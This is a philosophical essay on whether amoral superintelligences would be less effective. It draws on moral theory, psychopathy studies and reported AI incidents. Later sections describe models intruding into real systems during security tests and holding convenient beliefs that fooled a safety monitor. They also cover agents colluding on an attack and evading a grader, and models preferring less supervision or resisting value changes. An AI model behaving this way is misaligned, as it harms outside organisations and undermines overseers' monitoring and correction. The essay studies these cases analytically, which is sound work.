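An agent that cares only about paperclips can have consistent preferences, so if amorality defeats it, the cause must be something other than inconsistency. Socrates had such a cause in mind when he predicted that thieves who wronged one another would get nothing done. Anyone making a similar prediction about a superintelligence must explain how its indifference to morality would lead to fewer paperclips.

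Philosophers have suggested several such chains, which would give the machine very different reasons. A reason to keep its factories in good repair is only prudential. A reason to pay its suppliers whenever they might notice a missed payment supports outwardly moral behavior, which a machine can manage without caring about anyone. Only a reason to care about the suppliers for their own sake would support morality itself. The reason would also have to hold as the machine grows more powerful, since one that applies only among equals would not restrain a superintelligence.

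### Obsession and false belief

Korsgaard compares Plato's tyrant to a psychotic who organises everything around a delusion. This could ruin a human ruler. He might want to keep his throne so badly that he cannot bear to hear that his soldiers are deserting, and punishes the officers who tell him. Eventually nobody brings him bad news, and the rebellion takes him by surprise.

Something similar might happen to a machine. *Superintelligence as superethical*, by a different Petersen (Steve Petersen, 2016), describes a paperclip machine that is rewarded whenever its cameras show a big pile of paperclips. The machine may learn to stare at photographs of paperclips. Dung points to video games in which AI systems have collected rewards by moving in circles instead of playing as their makers intended.

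However, neither machine has to be wrong about anything. The one with the photographs may know what they are, but have turned out to want the reward rather than the paperclips. A machine that wants paperclips has good reason to distinguish photographs of paperclips from real ones, since photographs add nothing to the total. Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal. There are exceptions, such as a nervous climber who does better if she overestimates her chances, but most involve agents who cannot control their nerves.

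Amorality also doesn't seem to cause the distortion. A hospital machine rewarded for the sight of healthy patients could settle for photographs of them. The founder of a charity may care so much about the children that she refuses to believe her programme is failing. She and the tyrant both need to check their beliefs and listen to critics, and the reason is prudential.

Human tyrants probably become more deluded as they gain power, because fewer people dare to contradict them. Their officers flatter them out of fear and to further their own aims. A superintelligence that wanted to make paperclips might instead have copies of itself as assistants. These would share its goal, so they would have no motive to hide a shortage of steel. The superintelligence would also be better than a tyrant at catching its own mistakes, and could survive more of them.

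### The desires to help and not interfere

An agent needs its later self to finish what it starts, and it usually needs other people to at least leave it alone. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (2013), Michael Smith argues that an ideal agent would want everyone, including itself, to be able to think and act well.

Like Korsgaard, Smith starts from the standards that come with being a particular kind of thing. A good burglar, for example, reliably steals things without getting caught. An agent is something that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants, so on Smith's account a good agent knows the world it lives in and realises its desires in it. So far this standard has no more moral content than the burglar's, and Smith grants that a man who tortures babies for fun might meet it. He then argues that being a good agent requires more.

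1. An ideal agent has both capacities robustly. It can know the world and realise its desires across a wide range of circumstances, including ones in which it wants very different things.
2. In some of these circumstances the capacities conflict. Suppose a merchant wants to believe that his ship is safe. If he is perfect at realising his desires, he will believe it whether or not the ship has sunk. If he is perfect at knowing the world, he will believe it only if it is true.
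3. The conflict disappears if he has a stronger desire not to interfere with his own thinking. Smith can think of nothing else that would remove it equally well, so he concludes that every ideal agent has this desire and lets it override its personal wishes.
4. A merchant who arranges to deceive himself next week is no better an agent than one who deceives himself now. The same is true of someone who sets traps for his later self in case he changes his mind. An ideal agent therefore also wants its later self to be free and able to learn and act.
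5. It would be arbitrary to stop there. An agent directly controls only its present beliefs and desires, and its later ones lie outside that control, much as other people's do. An ideal agent therefore wants to help, and not interfere with, anyone whose ability to think and act depends on what it does.

Smith derives familiar duties from these desires. If a man promises to meet a friend at the movies and then stays home because he doesn't feel like going, he has given her a false belief and spoiled an evening she could have spent on something else. Lying, cheating and free-riding are wrong for similar reasons.

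If the argument works, a paperclip maximiser that turns people into wire is far from ideal. But this defeats the maximiser only if its lack of concern for people hinders it in some way. The early steps do describe real disadvantages, because a merchant who keeps himself ignorant will lose ships, and one who sabotages his later self will lose contracts. But these are reasons for prudence, and everything beyond prudence depends on the last step.

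### Missiles and strangers

The best-known attack on this argument is Bukoski's *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (2016). In *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, Lindeman sets out several of his objections and tries to answer them, though she isn't convinced that Smith's theory succeeds.

Bukoski asks why an ideal agent should preserve its own abilities. A good missile does not maintain itself indefinitely, because its job is to destroy itself when it hits the target. Lindeman replies that even a missile has to keep working until it gets there, and that an agent never reaches a point where its work is finished. Realising the things we care about most is like spending time with friends, which we can stop doing but cannot complete. This seems a good answer, and it also applies to a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, since no number of paperclips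 would be enough, but it shows only that the machine should preserve its abilities.

Bukoski also objects to Smith's comparison between later selves and other people, because my later self is me and a stranger is not. He thinks that unless Smith can explain why this difference is irrelevant, the comparison either lacks support or assumes the impartiality it was meant to prove. Another objection is that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. An excellent specimen of the kind "agent" may not be the same as a fully rational adviser, whose desires would indicate what we have reason to do. Lindeman answers that an agent without the desires Smith describes might damage its own judgement, and would then be right about what is worth wanting only by luck.

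She thinks Smith doesn't need the comparison between selves and strangers if he appeals to dependence. Agents need resources from others and need them not to interfere. Nobody can foresee whose help they will need. Only an agent that wants to help everyone can be certain that it will never, through its treatment of someone else, destroy an ability it will later rely on.

Lindeman accepts that this is demanding. As she understands Smith, an ideal agent is ready for every possibility, however unlikely. But an agent that wants results has to weigh how likely each possibility is against the resources that preparing for it would take. The maximiser might judge that a few thousand engineers were worth keeping in case it needed them, and that everyone else was worth more as raw material. Helping everyone is also risky, because some of the people the machine helps may use their abilities to switch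 it off, so an agent that wanted to be safe would help selectively. Lindeman mentions in a note that by helping someone I may enable him to hinder me later.

David Enoch, who invented the shmagent, critically examines Smith's theory in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*. According to Lindeman, Enoch asks why we should care about the function of agency. A paperclip maximiser would care about it only to the extent that doing so produced more paperclips.

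### Robust and fragile success

In a later version of the argument, Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, compares two conceptions of an ideal agent. On the one he associates with Hume, an ideal agent can want anything, as long as its desires are general and coherent and it has self-control. Such an agent living among others can count on success only if their desires happen to fit with its own, it can dominate them, or they cannot reach it. Smith calls its success fragile because a small change in circumstances could remove any of these advantages.

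On Smith's preferred conception, all ideal agents want to help and not interfere, and they live among other ideal agents. If one of them loses the desire not to interfere, he is open to criticism and can use his self-control to stop himself from interfering. This makes everyone's success more secure, which Smith takes as a reason to think his account of an ideal agent is the better one.

People are safer among neighbours who respect them, but that safety comes from what the neighbours want, and an actual agent cannot improve its neighbours simply by improving itself. A kind trader in a town full of swindlers will probably lose money. Smith's description of the ideal assumes good company, so we can't infer from it how a machine would fare if it became kind among unkind people.

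Domination is also one of Smith's own examples of how an amoral agent can succeed. A human dictator's domination is fragile because he may fall ill or lose his guards' loyalty. But the greater an agent's lead over everyone else, the more would have to change before it lost control. A superintelligence with reliable machinery and no rivals might be about as secure as anything can be. Insofar as Smith's argument predicts failure, it applies best to agents of roughly equal strength.

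### The advantages of being trustworthy

The kind trader would do better if her kindness changed how others treated her. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that it often does. He compared people who always do what benefits them most with people who are disposed to keep fair agreements, even when they could gain by cheating, if they expect their partners to keep them too. He assumed people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not infallibly.

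Suppose traders meet in pairs, and each decides whether to deliver what she promised. Each gets 2 if both deliver and 1 if neither does. If only one delivers, the cheat gets 3 and the victim gets nothing. Half the traders are opportunists, who always cheat. The other half are cooperators, who deliver only to traders they take to be cooperators too. Two cooperators recognise each other 80% of the time and otherwise both fail to deliver. Cooperators mistake opportunists for cooperators 20% of the time.

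A cooperator then averages 1.8 with other cooperators and 0.8 with opportunists, or 1.3 overall. An opportunist averages 1.4 with cooperators and 1 with other opportunists, or 1.2 overall. Cooperators do better because they get deals that opportunists miss. But if opportunists could pass for cooperators 40% of the time, they would average 1.4 and cooperators 1.2.

Gauthier's argument gives traders a reason to behave well even when no one is watching. If others can see what kind of trader someone is, the safest way for her to look trustworthy may be to actually be trustworthy. But the argument supports only a particularly reliable form of outward observance, and doesn't require her to care about her partners. An engineer could build a paperclip maximiser that never broke a contract, and it would keep its word to a steel supplier without caring what happened to him afterwards.

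It is hard to predict how translucent a superintelligence would be. It might be much better than people at hiding its intentions, or it might be able to prove its honesty by letting others inspect its program, which no human can do. Smith objects that Gauthier's theory implies that only translucent people have moral obligations, which he thinks would wrongly exclude many normal adults. The theory would also exclude an opaque machine, which would be more worrying.

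The bigger limitation is that a powerful machine may do better without a deal. Suppose it can seize the other trader's goods, so that without an agreement it gets 2.5 instead of 1. An honest deal would give it only 2, even if its partner is perfectly trustworthy and can read its mind. Smith raises a related objection to Gilbert Harman's theory, which bases obligations on people's shared intentions to cooperate. Smith objects that powerful, selfish people may have no need to share such intentions, and on Harman's theory they would then have no obligations to the rest of us.

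In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) imagines that a stronger AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and reads its source code. If the maximiser changes its goal to preserving ecosystems, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, about the size of a mountain. If it refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximiser works out that changing its goal will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites the goal.

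Bargaining can therefore change even what an agent ultimately wants. But the maximiser gives in only because it has met something stronger, and its captor could just as easily have demanded another amoral goal, such as making staples.

### The ability to question a goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a machine that never asked whether paperclips were worth making may be too narrow-minded to take over the world. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds good means to a given goal, from general intelligence of the human kind, which can also reflect on goals. They claim that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, but that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence. If so, nothing is both as capable and as unreflective as the paperclip maximiser is supposed to be. They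 accept that a purely instrumental system could still cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

They support this by describing how intelligent agents widen the frame in which they see a problem. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, but a general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may withdraw from a battle to win the war. Writers on AI risk expect a dangerous machine to do the same. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that looks beyond the board and realises it would play better with more electricity, or with no living opponents. Müller and Cannon ask why such a machine would stop widening the frame just before it wondered whether chess mattered so much. They imagine a similar machine that plays Go, and find it arbitrary to suppose it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not that some things are more important than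 winning.

Häggström replies that the machine can consider any thought that people can, but may not accept it. For example, as we become more intelligent, we become less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. The machine might consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false whenever killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged. If it means more suffering and less pleasure, the claim is true, but the machine can agree with it and still act as before.

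To reflect on its goal, the machine also needs a standard for comparing that goal with others. Häggström imagines the maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Because it still wants paperclips, it asks which goal would lead to more of them, and the answer is nearly always its current one. Dung adds that even if a machine can revise its goal, that ability gives it no reason to do so.

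People do sometimes change their deepest goals. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as the drive to breathe or eat, which we do not revise. This is hard to believe of hunger strikers, who put another goal above eating. He also suggests that a machine's goals may come from a training process that its own reasoning does not affect, which is more plausible, at least for systems that learn from rewards. Häggström thinks that human flexibility may partly reflect confusion about what we want. He says a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin is one of the closest human approximations to the maximiser's dedication.

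The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems mattered more. Häggström replied that a machine which did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this is somewhat circular, since it follows from what he means by a final goal but assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of this kind. It might be unable to if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act accordingly. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey about 65% of specialists in metaethics leaned towards moral realism and about 41% towards the view that moral judgements motivate, and he thinks realists are less likely than others to hold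 the second view.

The example of the general seems to me to favour Häggström, because she abandons the battle for the sake of the war. To question the war itself, she would have to care about something else, such as her soldiers' lives. Most people care about many things, so when they widen the frame they usually find some concern that counts against what they are doing. A machine that cares only about paperclips would find no such concern, however far it widened the frame.

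If Müller and Cannon were right, their argument would support morality, and it would probably grow stronger as machines became more intelligent. But it would not show that amorality defeats a capable agent, since the maximiser would lose interest in paperclips because it had stopped being amoral, not because it had failed to make them.

### Learning what the goal means

The maximiser's goal may be less clear than it looks. Petersen asks whether staples count as paperclips, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a computer simulation. He also asks whether something is still a paperclip if nobody can ever use it, because the machine has turned all the paper and people into paperclips. Programmers could settle only some of these questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn the rest of its goal.

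It is not obvious how anyone can learn a final goal. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that an agent can start with a vague goal and make it more precise by looking for the interpretation that best fits its other aims and beliefs. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money, we think he has learned something about what is worth wanting, not just switched goals.

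Petersen then argues that this search would lead the machine to ethics. Software can copy and alter itself, so it makes little difference to the maximiser whether its later self or a distinct descendant carries out its plans. A continuing purpose connects them. But the machine also got its purpose from its human designers, so it should see itself as continuing theirs, and they would have wanted paperclips that people could use. Even if its designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge, her purposes grew out of other people's. Since there is no sharp line at which to stop tracing purposes back, the machine would try to find the goal that best fits everyone's. Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

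He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He does not rely on Korsgaard's argument because he thinks Gibbard's coherent Caligula makes it highly controversial. He also concedes that his own argument would fail for a goal simple enough to specify in full, such as making objects of a certain alloy, shape and size. In that case, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble".

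The maximiser cares about its descendants' purposes because they will affect how many paperclips there are. Its designers' purposes explain where its goal came from, but that doesn't give it a reason to adopt them, even if the goal is vague. A woman whose parents had her so that someone would take over the farm can understand this and still become a dentist. The machine would have to consult its designers' wishes only if its goal were to make what they *meant* by paperclips. Otherwise it could settle the hard cases by any consistent rule, such as counting everything that has the right shape.

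If Petersen's argument succeeded, it would support morality itself, since the machine would make other people's purposes part of its own. Greater intelligence would not weaken the argument, because a more intelligent machine would be better at fitting many purposes together. But the argument applies only while the machine is still working out its goals. Once it had settled on a precise goal, it would have the usual reason to protect that goal from change.

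### Entangled learning

Peter Railton (2020), whom Dung quotes, gives a more direct reason to expect amoral machines to be less capable. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may have a common basis. A child who learns to notice that her friend is upset is learning a fact about the world, and she usually learns to care about it at the same time. If the two kinds of learning depend on each other, a system without the ethical kind might be seriously impaired in other ways, and the cognitive deficits of psychopaths may be some evidence for this. Railton claims only that responsiveness to ethics could be a deep feature of highly intelligent systems and hard to remove, not that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

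Dung's distinction between understanding morality and being moved by it applies here too, since a con artist can know exactly what would upset people without caring whether they are upset. If entangled learning brings only understanding, it supports only outward compliance with morality, and it might make an amoral machine more dangerous.

This is right, but the distinction doesn't settle whether a machine could easily learn one without the other. Two abilities can be distinct and still develop together, as hearing and speaking do in most children. Dung's evidence that goals and abilities are independent is that engineers can train a system to maximise more or less any reward, including the score in a video game. He acknowledges that it is an open question whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems under an equally wide variety of rewards. If it could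 not, some goals might be unavailable to a superintelligence trained in this way, though not necessarily the immoral ones. For example, a machine might need to learn from cooperating with a few partners and still care nothing for anyone else.

Entanglement would also matter most while a machine was developing. A superintelligence that could redesign itself might later separate abilities it could only learn together, keeping its understanding of people but removing any concern for them. Whether it would want to depends on what it cared about by then. A machine that had come to care about people for their own sake would have the same reason to protect that concern as the maximiser has to protect its interest in paperclips.

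## Evidence from people and from AI systems

Evidence about how amoral agents fare can test the claim about competence, but not the claims about authorship or defect. We can compare Socrates' prediction with what happens to people who care little about others and to AI systems that behave badly.

The comparison is only fair if the agents are otherwise alike. Callous people may also be reckless, and an AI system that cheats may also be more capable than one that doesn't. We need to know which trait caused such an agent's failure or success.

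### Callousness and impulsiveness

Psychopaths are probably the people closest to being amoral agents. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described them in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), drawing largely on his own patients. They were charming, often intelligent and free of delusions, and they lied without remorse but gained little by it. He listed poor judgement, failure to learn from experience and failure to follow any life plan among their typical features.

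Psychopaths appeared to reason well and to lack only feeling, which seemed to be a problem for philosophers who base morality on reason. Heidi Maibom replied in *Moral Unreason* (2005) that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired too. Jeanette Kennett, in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), compared them with autistic people, who may find it hard to read other people's feelings but still be conscientious about doing what is right. She concluded that psychopaths' moral failing lies more in their indifference to reasons than in their lack of empathy. If Maibom and Kennett are right, the same defect might make someone both wicked and ineffective, which is roughly what Socrates claimed.

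But Cleckley met most of his patients because their lives had gone wrong, and a successful psychopath had no reason to consult him. Cleckley suspected that milder cases existed, and described a businessman, a physician and a scientist who kept up successful careers.

Studies of ordinary workers largely avoid this problem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples with about 44,000 people. People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse at their jobs. The correlation was about −0.1, which would account for roughly 1% of the variation in performance. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) found that people with more psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders.

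This is a much smaller disadvantage than Socrates predicted, though few of the people in these studies would have been as callous as Cleckley's patients. Job performance also measures what the employer wants, so a salesman who gets rich by leaving with the firm's best clients may still get a terrible appraisal.

The word "psychopathy" also covers two groups of traits. One includes callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse, and the other includes impulsiveness, irresponsibility and poor self-control. Kennealy and colleagues (2010) pooled studies of how well each group of traits predicts violence. The effect size was 0.40 for the impulsive and antisocial traits and 0.11 for the callous and manipulative ones, and having both raised the risk by no more than the sum of their separate effects. Violence is a common reason people go to prison, though it is not the same as failure.

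Ishikawa and colleagues (2001) studied psychopathic men living in the community, with and without criminal convictions. The men without convictions did better on a test of flexible thinking than the convicted men, and better even than a comparison group of men who weren't psychopathic. However, the group without convictions had only about a dozen men.

Callousness makes psychopaths amoral, but impulsiveness seems to be the main thing that disrupts their plans. Cleckley's patients resemble Jeremy, the student who wasted his evening, more than they resemble Plato's tyrant. Kennett and Maibom could answer that the two groups of traits often occur together, perhaps because they have a common root in human beings. But this would be a fact about human psychology, and a machine that planned patiently for a single goal would be callous without being impulsive.

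### Consistent preferences in language models

Large language models, the programs behind today's AI assistants, learn by predicting human text and then receive further training in how to respond. We can use them to test the coherence writers' expectation that more capable systems will have more consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined 23 models. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, then showed each model two at a time and asked which it preferred, accepting only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would be counted as indifferent.

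They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Because models sometimes answer the same question differently, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x and y have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better such numbers predict the answers, the more nearly the model has a single ranking.

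More capable models had more consistent preferences. In the largest ones, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes. Their preferences between lotteries also came closer to maximising expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

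This is good evidence that consistency grows with capability, at least for choices answered in a single word. But the method could not detect a preferential gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. The man with that gap would have had to answer "A" or "B", and would have looked indifferent if he chose at random.

The models were also less consistent over time than at a single moment. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or a larger sum later, its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Other large models showed the same pattern. People who discount this way tend to change their minds. They may prefer $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, then take the $1,000 when the year is up.

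The models' preferences were not especially moral. GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing more than a middle-class American's. The researchers inferred these rates from a curve fitted to many answers, and the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly. More capable models were more averse to gaining power by coercion. They were also less willing to have their values changed, as Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted for agents with almost any goal.

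A ranking can be consistent even if it gives people such unequal weight. However, we can learn little from the study about how many different sets of values a capable model could have. The more capable models had more similar values, and the researchers suspect that this is because developers train them on much the same text. Testing the orthogonality thesis would require giving equally capable systems very different goals.

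### Failures on hard tasks

A model with consistent preferences may still act erratically when a task takes many steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail are steadily pursuing a wrong goal or just behaving randomly. They ran the same model on the same question at least thirty times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

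Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. One model answers 14 every time, so its bias is 4, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 16. Another answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance and mean squared error are both 16. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They used versions of this measure suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks.

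The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger this share became. This is partly because models think longer about harder questions. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still considerably more incoherent, although about equally accurate. In one family of models, incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy.

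In a simpler experiment, they trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the networks learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If so, the paperclip maximiser is a less likely danger, but its amorality is not the reason. The models behaved inconsistently when answering science questions and fixing software, which are not immoral aims. A benevolent system running hospitals would presumably be just as erratic.

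Error-incoherence can also mislead because it measures variance as a share of total error. Suppose a model's error falls from 100, of which 50 is variance, to 10, of which 8 is variance. Its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though its answers vary far less. A larger model could therefore count as more incoherent and still be much better at achieving its goals.

The tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers warn that bias might come to dominate if developers trained a model on a badly specified goal. They found that averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts. Irreversible actions can't be averaged this way, but a careful planner can compare many plans before acting. The researchers tested models from 2025, and in 2026 some newer models followed a plan for a day or more.

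### Reasons to carry on

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to find information hidden on a target machine. According to their instructions, they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. There were seven runs, each lasting 10 to 34 hours.

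Anthropic had at first been more lenient. Its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described three of the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had arguably reasonable grounds for thinking that everything was simulated. In its September assessment, the company withdrew much of this defence, finding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

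The worst case involved the model Claude Mythos 5. The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to other copies of the model. These copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly said so for only roughly 1%. The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect the real world. It acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers soon after it chose its plan, but almost never by the time it carried the plan out.

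This looks like the way Plato's tyrant, as Korsgaard reads him, loses his grip on reality. But the false belief did not obviously make the model less effective. It got past a long series of obstacles and into a real company's database. Anthropic does not report that the model found the hidden information in any of the seven runs, but in two of them the target machine could no longer be reached, so an honest model would have failed too.

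The false belief was useful in one respect, because it made the model's behaviour harder to detect. When the researchers gave the record to an automated monitor that looks for dangerous behaviour, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. The monitor flagged about 50% when that reasoning was removed. A con artist may be more convincing for the same reason if he half believes his own story.

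When the researchers altered the record to state unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original method of attack, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, knew that the company it was attacking was real but assumed it had permission. It acted against the company in about 69% of replays. This fell to about 23% when a notice on the system forbade access, and to zero when the instructions did. Both models seem to have had scruples that they could evade by adopting a convenient belief. If so, the distortion came from a conflict between finishing the task and respecting a limit, and a thoroughly amoral agent, which would recognise no such limit, would have had no motive to deceive itself.

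Korsgaard might find more support in another of the experiments, in which the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. A model that accepts a restriction and drops it a few steps later is not well unified over time, and people cannot trust it with long tasks. But the example supports unity more than it supports morality, because a model that had never accepted the restriction would have been steadier.

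### The thieves argument with 700 thieves

The behaviour of a large group of AI agents offers a rough test of Socrates' claim about thieves. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a security test in which each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many had tasks that could not be done as intended, and they were trying to learn how to fool the program that would grade them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the third works for the safety organisation Redwood Research.

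The agents treated one another rather well. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, divided up the work, and let others veto risky steps. The investigators saw little sign of free-riding. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run an experiment that might help the rest, occasionally after much pressure. Together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, however long it ran.

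When the agents failed to respect one another, the work suffered, much as Socrates would have expected. Some ignored requests to leave shared files alone, and others had to repair the damage. One announced a plan, gave the rest about forty seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began signing their messages cryptographically.

It did nothing for the company they were attacking. Like Socrates' thieves, the agents were just only towards one another. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task and sometimes wondered whether it was ethical, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at its height took part. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.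 But such scruples rarely changed what the group did.

Locke's robbers keep faith with each other for convenience, but these agents did more than that, since an agent that sacrificed its own run could not benefit from the result. They are therefore a poor test of whether selfish agents can cooperate. About 95% of them were copies of a single model, and one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. They were perhaps more like several copies of the paperclip maximiser than a gang of human thieves.

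The agents cooperated but wasted most of their effort. They worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but they believed that the grader would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to get around this check. OpenAI was not using a grader of that kind. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

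A defender of Socrates might count this as a disadvantage of injustice, because cheats have to guess what other people will check and honest agents don't. That seems fair, but the disadvantage is prudential, and better information would have removed it. We also don't know how the attack would have ended, because many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably when some outside process shut them down. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, and they warn that those readings may make the coordination look more impressive than it was.

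### Whether good and bad traits travel together

Peter Railton suggested that learning about the world and learning to care about others might depend on each other. Experiments on language models show that some traits are linked. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling the user. Afterwards it also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and praised the idea of AIs ruling over people. This did not happen when the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a class.

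The effect also works in the other direction. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained only to be helpful and trained it on 1,000 further examples. Half were ordinary helpful answers, and half were refusals to assist with one kind of wrong, either harassment or illegal acts. Separate sets of examples followed a consequentialist, a Kantian, a virtue-ethical and a "subordinate" code. In every case the model became safer generally, including in categories deliberately left out of its training. It also adopted the outlook behind its examples, so a model trained on consequentialist refusals to help with harassment tended to agree with other consequentialist claims.

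One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and further training selects one of them. This could explain why bad traits come with other bad traits, since people who secretly sabotage code tend to be unpleasant in other ways, at least in what people write about them. It doesn't explain why bad traits would come with a lack of ability, as Railton's suggestion requires, because the fiction in a model's training data includes many brilliant villains.

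Good traits do not always come together either. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models on a code based on Aristotle's ethics, which values honesty, justice and self-respect. These models were especially good at refusing to help with wrongdoing. But the more of this training they received, the more they showed traits that could be dangerous in a very powerful system, such as a preference for more resources and less supervision. Models trained to be subordinate to people showed the fewest of these traits but were the easiest to misuse. A model that resists correction because it values its independence may be more unified, in Korsgaard's sense, than one that obeys.

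We can find out whether bad conduct lowers capability by comparing models that differ in both. Anthropic tested several of its models in simulated versions of the incidents. In one test, the only way to finish a security exercise was to go outside its limits. In the other, the model had an ordinary programming task that it could not complete without trying to get out of its restricted environment.

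| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act | Runs with an attempt to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

More capable models did not consistently behave better or worse. Mythos 5 was far more capable than Opus 4.6 but behaved much worse in the first test. Mythos 5.1, the most capable of these models, behaved better than Mythos 5 in both tests. The exact figures warrant caution because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and any model that dismissed the situation as a simulation was correct.

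Training probably explains more of the difference. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic made two versions. It trained one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible instead of trying to get around the obstacle. It trained the other without these exercises and also penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

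The people who used the second version preferred it, whereas we would expect it to have been harder to work with if respect for limits were part of what makes a model capable. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of respecting limits, since the penalty for unnecessary questions may have made the difference, and Anthropic no longer thinks that the exercises did much to make the first version lazy. So it provides little evidence that either better or worse conduct makes a model much less capable.

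These experiments cannot settle Railton's question about how an intelligent mind develops, because every model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people owe one another, before anyone trained it to behave well or badly. To test directly whether a mind develops as he suggests, researchers would have to train a system to the same level of ability without that material.
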